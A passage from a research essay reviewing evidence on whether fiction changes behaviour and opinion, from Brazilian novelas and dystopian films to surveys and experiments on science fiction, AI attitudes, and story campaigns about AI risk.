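In records of individual women, the chance of giving birth in a given year was 0.6 percentage points lower where Globo was available, or 6% below the average. La Ferrara and colleagues compare this with the effect of two more years of schooling. There was no significant effect on women under 25. The reduction was 8% for those aged 25 to 34 and 11% for those aged 35 to 44, which suggests that women stopped having children earlier rather than starting later. Poorer and less educated households responded most.

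Some other change that reached each area at the same time as Globo's signal could have caused the fall in births. This is less likely because births did not start to fall before the signal arrived, and a signal in neighbouring areas made no difference. Politics also decided much of the timing, because governments gave broadcasting licences to allies. Still, these checks cannot rule out every local change that came with television.

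It is harder to show that the stories, rather than other things on television, made the difference, but La Ferrara and colleagues offer several clues. A rival network that mostly showed imported programmes had no significant effect on births. Globo's effect was larger for women close in age to that year's heroines. Parents also took names from the novelas. Urban Demographics' *Media Exposure and Reproductive Behavior* (2013) quotes the study's finding that the chance of a leading novela character's name being among an area's twenty most popular baby names was about 33% in areas with Globo's signal and 8.5% in areas without it. The data don't record who watched what, so advertisements and other Globo programmes may have contributed. In the version published in 2012, La Ferrara and colleagues still conclude that novelas influenced women's choices.

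Nobody seems to have planned this effect. The novelas never discussed family planning directly. Some writers did want to change society, and used their plots to promote women's independence and other ideas the military government disliked. But La Ferrara and colleagues also give a practical reason for the small families. A typical novela follows four or five households, and if each had six children, the audience would lose track of the characters.

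Novelas had advantages that a single film about AI would lack. Viewers followed them for years and recognised the settings, and many were about to make the decision that the stories were about. If fiction about AI can influence people in a similar way, it may be through ordinary dramas whose characters use AI systems every day while the plot is about something else.

### Dystopian films and political violence

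The novelas' influence on family size was probably a side effect of how the writers built their plots. Jones and Paris, two political scientists, found a more troubling effect in their experiments with dystopian fiction in which ordinary people suffer under a cruel and powerful elite. They used two stories about a young heroine who fights back: *The Hunger Games*, where a government forces children to fight to the death on television, and *Divergent*, where a government sorts people into factions and controls some of their minds.

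Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments with 973 people. Participants in the dystopian groups read about 1,700 words from the start of a novel, then watched about 17 minutes of scenes from the films based on it. They then rated various actions against a government that people see as unjust, from 0 (never justifiable) to 100 (always justifiable). Another group answered the same questions before reading or watching anything.

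- **Experiment 1** compared each of the two series with no media, using 272 adults recruited online.
- **Experiment 2** added scenes from the *Fast and Furious* action films, with crashes, explosions and fistfights but no oppressive government. The participants were 408 students from 28 colleges.
- **Experiment 3** replaced the action films with real news about the violent protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014. The participants were 293 students at one university.

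The differences in average ratings were:

| Comparison | Violent protest | Armed rebellion |
|---|---|---|
| *The Hunger Games* and no media, experiment 1 | +8 | +8 |
| *Divergent* and no media, experiment 1 | +6 | +10 |
| *The Hunger Games* and no media, experiment 2 | +7 | +9 |
| *The Hunger Games* and no media, experiment 3 | +5 (not significant) | +5 (not significant) |
| *The Hunger Games* and Thai news, experiment 3 | +7 | +6 (not significant) |

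In Jones and Paris's three experiments combined, *The Hunger Games* raised the average rating for armed rebellion from 20 to 27, still much closer to "never" than to "always". Ratings for damaging property and for cyber-attacks also rose, while the rating for civil disobedience stayed at just over 70.

The evidence is strongest in the first two experiments. Jones and Paris tested only for differences in the direction they predicted, which makes significance easier to reach, but the figures for armed rebellion in those experiments would also pass the usual stricter test. The third experiment is weaker because none of its ratings differed significantly from those of the group that saw nothing, although both figures in the table point the same way as in the first two. Participants do not seem to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since only 2 of the 973 guessed a hypothesis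 correctly.

In Good Authority, a political science publication, Jones and Paris write that the action films produced no significant rise in support for violence. This counts against the idea that any exciting violence would have the same effect, but the evidence is inconclusive because the action clips lasted under six minutes, came with no reading, and left viewers comparatively unmoved. On a scale from 0 to 1, viewers of *The Hunger Games* rated themselves 0.37 for feeling inspired and 0.40 for feeling upset, while viewers of the action films rated themselves 0.11 for both.

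Jones and Paris conclude from their third experiment that fiction can be more powerful than real news. The Thai material was as long as the film clips and slightly more violent, but its story was far less clear. One article explained that Thailand's government was democratically elected and still had strong support in its core areas. The other quoted a government supporter who said that the Bangkok elite removes governments chosen by voters elsewhere. A student could easily finish reading unsure which side was unjust, whereas *The Hunger Games* leaves no doubt. The difference in effect may therefore come from a clear villain and a hero to cheer for, which a news report or documentary could also have. To isolate the effect of fiction, Jones and Paris would have needed to present the same story as true to some people and as invented to others.

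The two series did not make viewers more likely to think that women are suited to leadership or combat, even though both have heroines who lead and fight. In the third experiment, students who saw *The Hunger Games* were less supportive of women in combat roles than those who saw nothing, by 9 points on a 100-point scale. Viewers' trust in politicians did not fall, although many people expect dystopian stories to make audiences cynical.

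A writer who wants to warn people about AI could run into the same problem. A novel about a corporation whose AI system enslaves the public might be meant to win support for safety testing, but readers could conclude that sabotaging data centres is justified. Only a test on readers would show which lesson they took, and the results for the heroines suggest that the author's guess would be unreliable.

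Participants had less than half an hour of exposure and answered straight afterwards, so it is unclear how long these effects last. Rating rebellion more favourably also does not mean that someone will rebel. Jones and Paris write that dystopian fiction is very unlikely to cause mass protest by itself, because protest depends on grievances, resources and opportunity. Where people already have those, a film can give them a symbol. *It’s the End of the World and They Know It* cites a *New York Times* report from November 2014 about Thai protesters detained for using the salute from *The Hunger Games*. The salute shows that the protesters knew the film and found it useful, but not that the film made them protest.

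### Fiction that reaches decision-makers

A story could also affect policy by persuading a few powerful people, even if the general public ignored it. The usual example is Tom Clancy, who wrote bestselling thrillers about spies, submarines and the Cold War. As Jones and Paris report in Good Authority, the scholars J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave found evidence that Clancy's novels shaped key aspects of American foreign policymaking under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush.

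Claims that a novel influenced government policy are difficult to establish because no one can observe how the same government, such as the Reagan administration, would have acted without it. A diary or a memo can prove that an official read a book and was impressed by it, but not that the book changed the official's mind. Officials also like books that agree with them, and may use a thriller to illustrate a policy they already favour. More convincing evidence would be a record of an official changing position after reading the book, or ordering a review of a danger that nobody in the government had been considering.

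Even a well-documented case would be an uncertain guide for people writing about AI. Clancy wrote to entertain a mass market, and the officials among his readers had advisers who could tell them where he had got the weapons wrong. An official reading a novel about advanced AI may have less expert knowledge to check it against, so the novel and its mistakes could have more influence. Novels that failed to influence officials are also easy to overlook, because people remember the thriller that a president recommended, but nobody keeps a list of the ones that officials read and forgot.

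## Whether fiction has shaped public views of AI

Films have shown AI turning on people since at least 1968, when the computer HAL 9000 killed astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Many people assume that decades of such films have made the public afraid of AI. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2024) interviewed experts who blamed popular culture for polarised views of AI and for distracting the public from what it can do now.

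Those experts were describing other people's reactions. Researchers who have questioned the public have found only weak and inconsistent links between science fiction and opinions about AI. Few of them have tested a story, and most of the relevant experiments used headlines, articles, pictures or a change of wording.

### Surveys of science-fiction viewers

The simplest approach is to ask people how much science fiction they watch and what they think of AI. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again six months later. They scored support for AI from 0 to 4, based on whether people favoured developing it, spending public money on it or banning it.

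People who watched science fiction nearly every day scored about 0.12 points higher on support for AI than those who rarely watched it, after adjustment for age, education, politics, news habits and other factors. This difference was roughly an eighth of a standard deviation and was not statistically significant. Science-fiction viewing also did not predict whether a person's support rose or fell over the following six months, but following technology news did. Support among people who followed such news almost daily changed by about 0.3 points more in AI's favour than support among those who rarely did.

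Brewer and colleagues also asked people for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. The most common answer was robots. About 11% mentioned science fiction, and only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named the *Terminator* films or Skynet, the films' AI that tries to wipe out humanity. Those who mentioned science fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else. Frequent viewers were no more likely than other people to describe AI as a danger.

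These results count against the idea that each additional film makes a viewer more fearful, but they can't rule out an influence that everyone shares. If people who never watch science fiction have still absorbed the Terminator from jokes and advertisements, their views will resemble those of fans, and comparing the two groups won't reveal the influence. The same survey contains a hint of such an influence. News stories at the time presented AI as progress more often than as a danger (55% of stories, against 33%), but people's own comments mentioned danger more often than progress (13% against 9%). Films may be part of the reason, though a general unease about technology would explain the difference equally well.

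Brewer and colleagues did find stronger links within some groups. Among people who followed technology news closely, predicted support was 2.89 for science-fiction fans and 2.30 for non-viewers. Among fans, predicted support was lower for those who often discussed technology with friends and family (1.77) than for those who never did (2.65). Perhaps the news made frightening films seem exaggerated, while people talked more about the frightening ones because they are more fun to discuss. But all the combinations that Brewer and colleagues tested explained less than 1% of the variation in attitudes, and they had not predicted the result for conversation.

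*Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024), a later survey of 1,035 Americans, found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI image generators.

However, people choose what they watch. Someone who loves gadgets may enjoy science fiction and welcome new software for the same reason. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2022) found that younger adults, heavier users of technology and people who follow science and technology news were more likely to support AI development. If those people also watch more science fiction, viewing would be correlated with support even if it had no effect on their opinions. Researchers can adjust for age and education, but they rarely have data on how much someone liked robots as a child. People's opinions could also affect which stories they enjoy, as beliefs about conspiracies seemed to with *The X-Files*.

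### A film about a helpful robot

Appel, Krause and colleagues avoid this problem with an experiment in *Meaning Through Fiction*. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine, and has nothing to do with robots. The students found the two films equally absorbing.

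Straight afterwards, and again about 16 days later, they answered questions about human-like robots that care for elderly people. The answers used a five-point scale:

| Outcome | Difference straight afterwards | Difference about 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Having a clear idea of what such robots would do | +1.00 | +0.97 |
| Willingness to use one | +0.16 (not significant) | +0.12 (not significant) |

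The first result is large and lasted, but it is unsurprising, because one of the questions asked whether students could name chores a robot might do for an old person, and they had just watched a robot doing them. The second result is very imprecise, since the immediate figure is consistent with anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two thirds.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that science fiction indirectly makes people more willing to accept new technology. Viewers of the robot film scored 1.00 point higher on how clear their idea of robots was. Each point of clarity went with a 0.38-point stronger feeling among students that robots fitted their own lives and principles, and each point of that feeling went with 0.79 points more willingness to use a robot. Multiplying the three numbers gives a statistically significant indirect effect of 0.30 points.

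Random assignment supports only the first of those three steps. The other two rest on correlations among students, some of whom may already have liked robots. The questions also overlap, since saying that care robots fit one's principles is very close to saying one would use them. The film's total effect was only 0.16 points, so if it added 0.30 points by this route, something else about it must have taken away nearly half of that. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer picture of a robot may put some people off.

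The experiment was too small to settle the question. With 56 people, it had about a one in seven chance of detecting an effect as large as the average Rahmani and colleagues found for stories. It would have needed about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance. The researchers also didn't ask participants about the dangers of AI.

Appel and colleagues describe two other experiments relevant to whether fiction about AI affects views of the real world. In one, by Mara and Appel, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. In the other, Rapp and colleagues placed information in either realistic or fantastical stories. Readers later used this information to answer questions about the real world, but relied on it less when the story was fantastical. Science fiction may therefore influence real-world beliefs less than realistic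 fiction does, as Nera and colleagues suspected was the case with *The X-Files*.

No experiment from 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to read or watch fiction about benevolent AI. The closest evidence on whether such stories change people's minds is still this small experiment with *Robot and Frank*, which took place years before ChatGPT.

### Killer robots

Researchers have also tested whether frightening fiction affects views of real autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. Opponents call these weapons "killer robots", and supporters complain that the phrase exploits fears people picked up from films. Writing in Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe a survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They asked people which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots.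 Half the sample answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered afterwards.

Overall, the people who answered the film questions first were not more opposed to such weapons. They should have been if thinking about the Terminator makes people more afraid of them. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference either. Carpenter had found the same in an earlier survey of 1,000 Americans, which she reported on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. A majority opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed.

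Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. The link appeared only among the most devoted fans. Being a fan was not randomly assigned, so these people's opposition could have the same causes as their taste in films. The effect of question order is better evidence because Young and Carpenter randomized the order. But patterns found in only part of a sample, when the whole sample shows nothing, often disappear when someone repeats the study.

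When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical objections. These answers support the sociologist Jenny Kitzinger's argument that blaming science fiction for public fears can be a way to explain away well-founded concerns.

Together with the survey on image generators, the results suggest that science-fiction fans have no single attitude to AI. They were keener than other people on image generators and more hostile to machines that kill. Campaigners who hope that films will move opinion for or against AI may find that viewers don't treat AI as one issue.

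Pictures from films have also had little effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed some Americans menacing AIs from films, and showed others virtual assistants, personal robots or no picture. The images did not change support for developing, funding or banning AI. But people were more supportive of AI after reading accompanying text that said it brings social progress than after reading that it could unleash disaster.

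These experiments are a weak test of fiction's influence because they reminded people of films that most already knew about. If *The Terminator* made someone wary of intelligent machines at fifteen, showing them an image from the film thirty years later may add nothing. Only an experiment with an unfamiliar story can show how people's views change when they first encounter it.

### Warnings without a story

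Much larger experiments have tested the effects of factual accounts of AI risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments tested whether talk of human extinction makes people care less about present problems such as biased decisions and misinformation.

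Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so they would all sound alike. Hoes and Gilardi call these "narratives", but the headlines had no characters or plots, so we can't tell from the results how a story would affect readers.

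The effects of the headlines about existential risk, compared with no headlines, were:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
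| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| How serious immediate harm would be | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How serious immediate harm would be | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they were testing many hypotheses, some of which would appear significant by chance. By the usual standard of 0.05, the headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, at least on the five-point scale. The result was weaker on the ten-point scale, even though it offers more answers to choose from. The only sign of distraction, in May, fell just short of significance and did not recur in June.

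People can also think that AI could cause a catastrophe without expecting one. In the June experiment, a few headlines made existential harm seem somewhat more possible, but it did not become people's main worry. Every group rated it as less likely than immediate harm.

Longer texts can change opinions too. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was much stronger, with data about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they had not. For safety testing, the ratio was 37.

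The data were inconclusive on whether the articles increased the belief that humans could lose control of AI, which many warnings about AI are meant to convey. The result for safety testing is also less certain, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, and the new wording could explain some of the change. They asked about AI's overall effect on society in the same words both times, so that comparison is more reliable. However, they did not measure whether the change lasted, and people may have guessed what the researchers expected after reading three alarming articles in a row.

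Most of the 815 people in this experiment read neutral explanations of AI. In some versions the systems "think" and "behave", and in others they "exhibit patterns". The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. The result suggests that a writer can't change how people see AI just by describing it as if it were a person, though human-sounding verbs fall far short of making an AI a character with wishes and a history.

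### What people can imagine

Fiction could affect people without changing what they believe, by making some futures easier to picture than others. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. They interviewed 30 in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the other 30 in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately to say what they expected to happen.

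Students easily imagined bad futures, such as wars against robots and machine dictatorships, and about a third of the students used a film as shorthand. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vaguer and much closer to the present, with machines doing the housework or healthcare improving. Only a few students could think of a film or series to help them describe a good future, and their examples included *Her* and *Elysium*, neither of which is a simple picture of a happy future.

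Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures imagination gap. It did not come from a belief that the films were accurate, since only two of the 60 students thought science fiction highly realistic and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it heavily exaggerated something true, and placed its disasters 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more optimistic about AI in reaction to the films' gloom.

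Fifty of the 60 Budapest students mentioned science fiction without a prompt, a far larger share than the 11% in the American survey. The methods largely explain the difference. Brewer and colleagues asked for a first thought in a small text box, whereas the students talked for at least half an hour and had to invent a disaster. Even so, the interviews support the idea that films can affect people who haven't seen them. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

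Showing that films caused the gap is harder, because disasters may be easier to describe than good societies, whatever the subject. One student made a similar point, that a future in which everyone is happy has less potential for drama. Vicsek and Pinter could test their explanation by asking the same questions about a technology that film-makers have mostly ignored. If people find bad futures easier to imagine than good ones by the same margin for that technology, science fiction is probably not responsible.

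If films are responsible, hopeful stories might give people a more detailed idea of what they want from AI, even if the stories changed nobody's opinion of the risks. Several of the students asked for such stories.

### Films and first-hand experience

Recent polls show public unease about AI, but not terror. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that people saw both risks and benefits, with no sharp divide along party lines. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported in June 2025 that people see AI science and scientists more negatively than climate science or science in general.

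*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk were the least persuasive in every demographic group, and those about risks to jobs and children were the most persuasive. Existential risk is the danger that most resembles a film, so if films had taught people what to fear, one would expect the opposite result.

This result could also mean that people dismiss a serious concern about AI because it sounds like the plot of a film, as Vicsek and Pinter suggest they may. If so, *The Terminator* did shape opinion, by making an AI catastrophe familiar and slightly ridiculous. The polls can't separate this explanation from the simpler one, that people worry most about things that could happen to them soon. Researchers could test it by giving all participants the same warning about AI, reminding half of them of a similar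 film, and seeing whether that half took the warning less seriously.

People who use AI every day can form their ideas of it without films. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed students in Budapest in two rounds, three years apart. In the first round, many students had used nothing more advanced than Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas about AI. In the second, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator. Students in that round relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. The assumption that AI could never be creative had also mostly disappeared. Each round involved different students, so some of the change may reflect who took part, but the spread of AI into everyday use over those three years is a plausible cause.

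Using AI does not necessarily make people less afraid of it. Some of the later students said that using ChatGPT had made them realize how exaggerated the films were. Others thought that if a machine could already talk this well, the films might be right. In *Trust, experience, and innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) found that experience with chatbots, trust in science and views on how cautiously to treat new technology were among the main factors associated with how concerned Americans were about AI.

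Opposite reactions like these could cancel out in a poll. The Wisconsin researchers found that attitudes in October 2025 were similar to those in their 2022 report, which came out before ChatGPT. Chatbots therefore seem to have changed the overall balance of opinion little, even if many individuals changed their minds. To find out whether experience now matters more than films, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years, recording what they watch, how they use AI and what they think of it.

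## Whether a campaign of stories could shift opinion on AI risk

Several organisations now pay for stories they hope will change how the public thinks about AI. Technology companies and their investors pay mostly for hopeful stories, while groups worried about catastrophe pay mostly for warnings. None seems to have published measurements of how its stories affected public opinion, so any estimate has to start from how many people a story reaches and how much it changes each person's views.

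### Hopeful stories

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers, has run such projects since at least 2022. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, complains in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about FLI's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". She thinks people can't steer towards a good future unless they can imagine one.

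The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered $100,000 in its first contest for plausible, hopeful worlds in which people live alongside human-level AI. *Here are the finalists from FLI's USD100k worldbuilding* reports about 150 entries. A story about a town where AI serves every resident equally until a murder disrupts the town won a second contest, for television scripts. FLI's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* also lists a podcast, a course and Tomorrow's AI, a website from August 2025 with 13 scenarios, some good and some bad. FLI's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant, announced in May 2026, to get storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media.

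People who enter a world-building contest or take a course on the future are probably already interested in AI. The scripts could reach a wider audience, but only if somebody produces them.

The Future Vision XPRIZE deals with that problem by paying for production. XPRIZE, a foundation that runs innovation contests, launched the $3.5 million competition in March 2026 with Google and the talent company Range Media Partners. Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that XPRIZE's founder, Peter Diamandis, was tired of films like *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina* and wanted "optimistic sci-fi". Moonshots' *An invitation from befores & afters*, a pitch for the final, lists the investors Ben Horowitz and Cathie Wood among the event's backers.

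In September, judges picked *The Gifted* from more than 2,500 entries to win the Future Vision XPRIZE. *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026) describes a plot in which an 11-year-old boy recreates his dead mother's voice in code, and something emerges across the town's networks that quietly cares for everyone. The film-maker won $100,000, plus $2.5 million towards a feature. Some AI safety researchers would be alarmed by an AI that spread through a town's networks, however kind it was, so the film may reassure people about something these researchers warn of.

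Google has also commissioned short films, including one directed by Michael Keaton, under the name "AI on Screen".

### Warning stories

*AI 2027*, the scenario by the AI Futures Project, is the best-known recent warning in narrative form. It got a lot of press, but there seems to be no randomised test of its effect on readers' opinions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, whose authors work at the Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, doubts that it moved the general public. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, and the plot depends on AI that improves itself faster and faster, so the events may feel unrealistic to many readers.

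Other groups are paying for online video. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that safety advocates have now turned to social media creators. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, says the reason is a "massive awareness gap with the public".

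Two experiments come close to testing stories like these. In 2023, researchers gave short stories about AI risks to people recruited online. ChatGPT had drafted the stories, and the researchers had edited them to keep length and tone constant. They concluded, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, that vivid stories raise concern more. The participants weren't a representative sample.

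The other experiment is about climate change but has a stricter design. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a randomised test on 1,654 American parents, some of whom read personalised letters from the future. The letters increased parents' empathy for future generations but produced no detectable change in support for climate policy or in donations, and hardly changed readers' fear or motivation to act. A film about AI could similarly move an audience without making them more likely to support a law.

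### From viewers to a whole public

Suppose that 2% of adults watch a film that warns about AI. Suppose too that it moves each viewer by 0.112 SD, the average for stories tested in the field, on a question that splits opinion evenly. On a bell curve, a shift of that size takes agreement among viewers from 50% to about 54.5%. The change across the whole population is

2% × 4.5 points = 0.09 points.

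In a country with 250 million adults, that means 5 million viewers and about 225,000 extra people who agree, a national change of 0.09 points. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a pollster would need to question nearly five million people before the film and as many again afterwards. The estimate is also shaky because the field average has a wide confidence interval, whose ends correspond to national changes of −0.06 and +0.24 points.

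A campaigner might object that a hit film would do much better. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, and then all of them together.

| Assumption | Change in national agreement | Evidence for the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of adults watch, each moved by 0.112 SD | +0.09 points | Field experiments on other subjects |
| 20% watch | +0.9 points | Some entertainment reaches this many people, but most films don't |
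| 2% follow a series with three times the effect | +0.26 points | Serials have changed norms and births, but nobody has shown that effects add up this way |
| Each viewer passes a quarter of the effect to two other people | +0.13 points | Audiences do talk, but the fraction is a guess |
| All three changes together | +4.0 points | None for the combination |

Reach matters most and is the easiest of the three to check, because ticket sales and viewing figures measure it. Repetition is harder to judge. The best evidence on long-running series comes from studies of the reconciliation drama in Rwanda and Globo's novelas in Brazil, but neither study compared the effect of one episode with that of fifty.

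Word of mouth could help or hurt a campaign. In Brewer and colleagues' survey, the science-fiction fans who talked most about technology tended to support AI less, so a hopeful film might start conversations that undo its effect.

The arithmetic also leaves out who the viewers are. A campaign doesn't need a mass audience if it persuades a few officials, but there is little good evidence that fiction does this. ControlAI's staff of three persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology entrepreneur. They used the argument that AI could cause extinction, which suggests that officials will listen to that argument without seeing a film.

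The 225,000 extra people could also matter if they became active. When the campaign group PauseAI held its largest protest yet, in London in February 2026, about 300 people came. But agreement rarely leads to action that takes time or money. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel et al., 2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations.

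### What a campaign is up against

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers from 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI, if its development goes unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. An increase of 20 points is very large by the standards of this research. But people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are rarely typical of the public, and this audience's median estimate was already 50% before the event. The study also had no comparison group, and attendees may have given the answers they thought the speaker would like.

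Asking people whether they have changed their minds inflates the result further. In a pilot by Wilson, 79% of participants reported more concern after reading about catastrophic risks for about three minutes. Hoes and Gilardi compared readers with a control group and found a rise of only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

Rival stories are a second obstacle. If a film that warns about AI and a hopeful one reach equally large audiences and shift opinion equally in opposite directions, they cancel out in a national poll. Hopeful stories have more funding, since the XPRIZE competition alone was worth 14 times FLI's grant for stories about AI safety. However, studios have made films about dangerous AI for decades without any sponsor, and a hopeful film competes with all of them.

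News can move opinion much more than either. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later a senior safety researcher publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes how the story spread worldwide and cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of Americans thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. The figure was 63% in a poll published in mid-September 2026 in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The wording of the two polls may differ, so the ten-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the news. But if the news caused even a tenth of the gap, that would be about eleven times the effect of the film in the example.

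In these polls, most Americans already say they believe what a warning film would tell them, so it is unclear what such a film would achieve. In the YouGov survey, though, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. The few experiments on whether stories can make an issue more important to people are inconclusive. Beliefs may also be hard to change in Britain, where *UK Compass*, a report on a survey of 2,774 adults, found that people had already formed strong views about AI, most of them protective.

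The last obstacle is distrust of the sponsor. Film Stories' *Google launches 'AI on screen' initiative* said Google wanted everyone to "stop worrying and learn to love artificial intelligence". If stories work partly because audiences don't notice the attempt to persuade them, coverage like that should weaken the films. In Seismic's polling, 42% of people thought AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they do. Rahmani and colleagues, however, found that dramas made to persuade worked about as well as ordinary entertainment. Many of those dramas promoted health, though, and a charity encouraging HIV tests has less to gain from its audience than a company selling AI.

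### Extinction or everyday harms

A campaign also has to choose which danger to write about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that stories about extinction are the wrong choice for the general public because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. It recommends starting with threats to jobs, children and relationships, and using the resulting public pressure to win safety testing, independent audits and liability rules. Such laws would also help against catastrophic risks.

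They admit that *The Day After*, a frightening 1983 television film about nuclear war, seems to contradict them, since by their own account it affected public opinion and policy. They think it had this effect because its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the Second World War. Nothing similar prepares an audience for an AI takeover.

Their main evidence is the test on Americans in which messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing which of four messages, drawn at random from a set of 18, was most likely to make them act and which was least likely. This method ranks the messages against each other, but it can't show whether any of them would change what people do.

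It also provides little evidence about stories. The message the researchers classed as storytelling did badly, but it was one sentence long: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

A randomised trial in Britain by the research group Social Change Lab supports part of the argument. The trial had 3,467 adults each read about one of several harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental damage scored 100, jobs scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition. Anger was the emotion most strongly linked to action, ahead of fear and anxiety, according to the group's own account, *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026).

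Messages about extinction ranked last in both studies, but the top message differed. Jobs ranked first in America but did only moderately well in Britain, and the American test included no message about the environment. The top message in one country might therefore be a poor choice for a campaign in the other.

The evidence on trends is even weaker. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Seismic for the claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but a paper Seismic co-authored describes that concern as steady at around 60%.

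The reply to this argument is that warnings about extinction and messages about immediate harms serve different purposes. Warnings about extinction have persuaded parliamentarians, who can act without a mass movement. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, these warnings did not reliably distract people from immediate harms, so a campaign can use both. Campaigns about immediate harms can also succeed without addressing extinction risk. For example, stopping a data centre to protect a town's water supply does nothing about how companies test their models. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* concedes that its strategy could end in shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots, unless campaigners connect each harm to wider rules.

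The best compromise for a writer is probably a story about a believable failure in a familiar setting, caused by a decision that would lead to catastrophe if the AI system were more powerful. A hospital drama could follow a nurse who discovers that a company hid its AI system's test results. The audience would have someone to be angry with, and people worried about extinction also want the law that would have protected the patients. Nobody has tested whether viewers would make that connection.

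### A trial that could settle it

People outside a laboratory can choose not to watch a film, so the trial should randomise who is offered it and count everyone who gets an offer, including those who ignore it.

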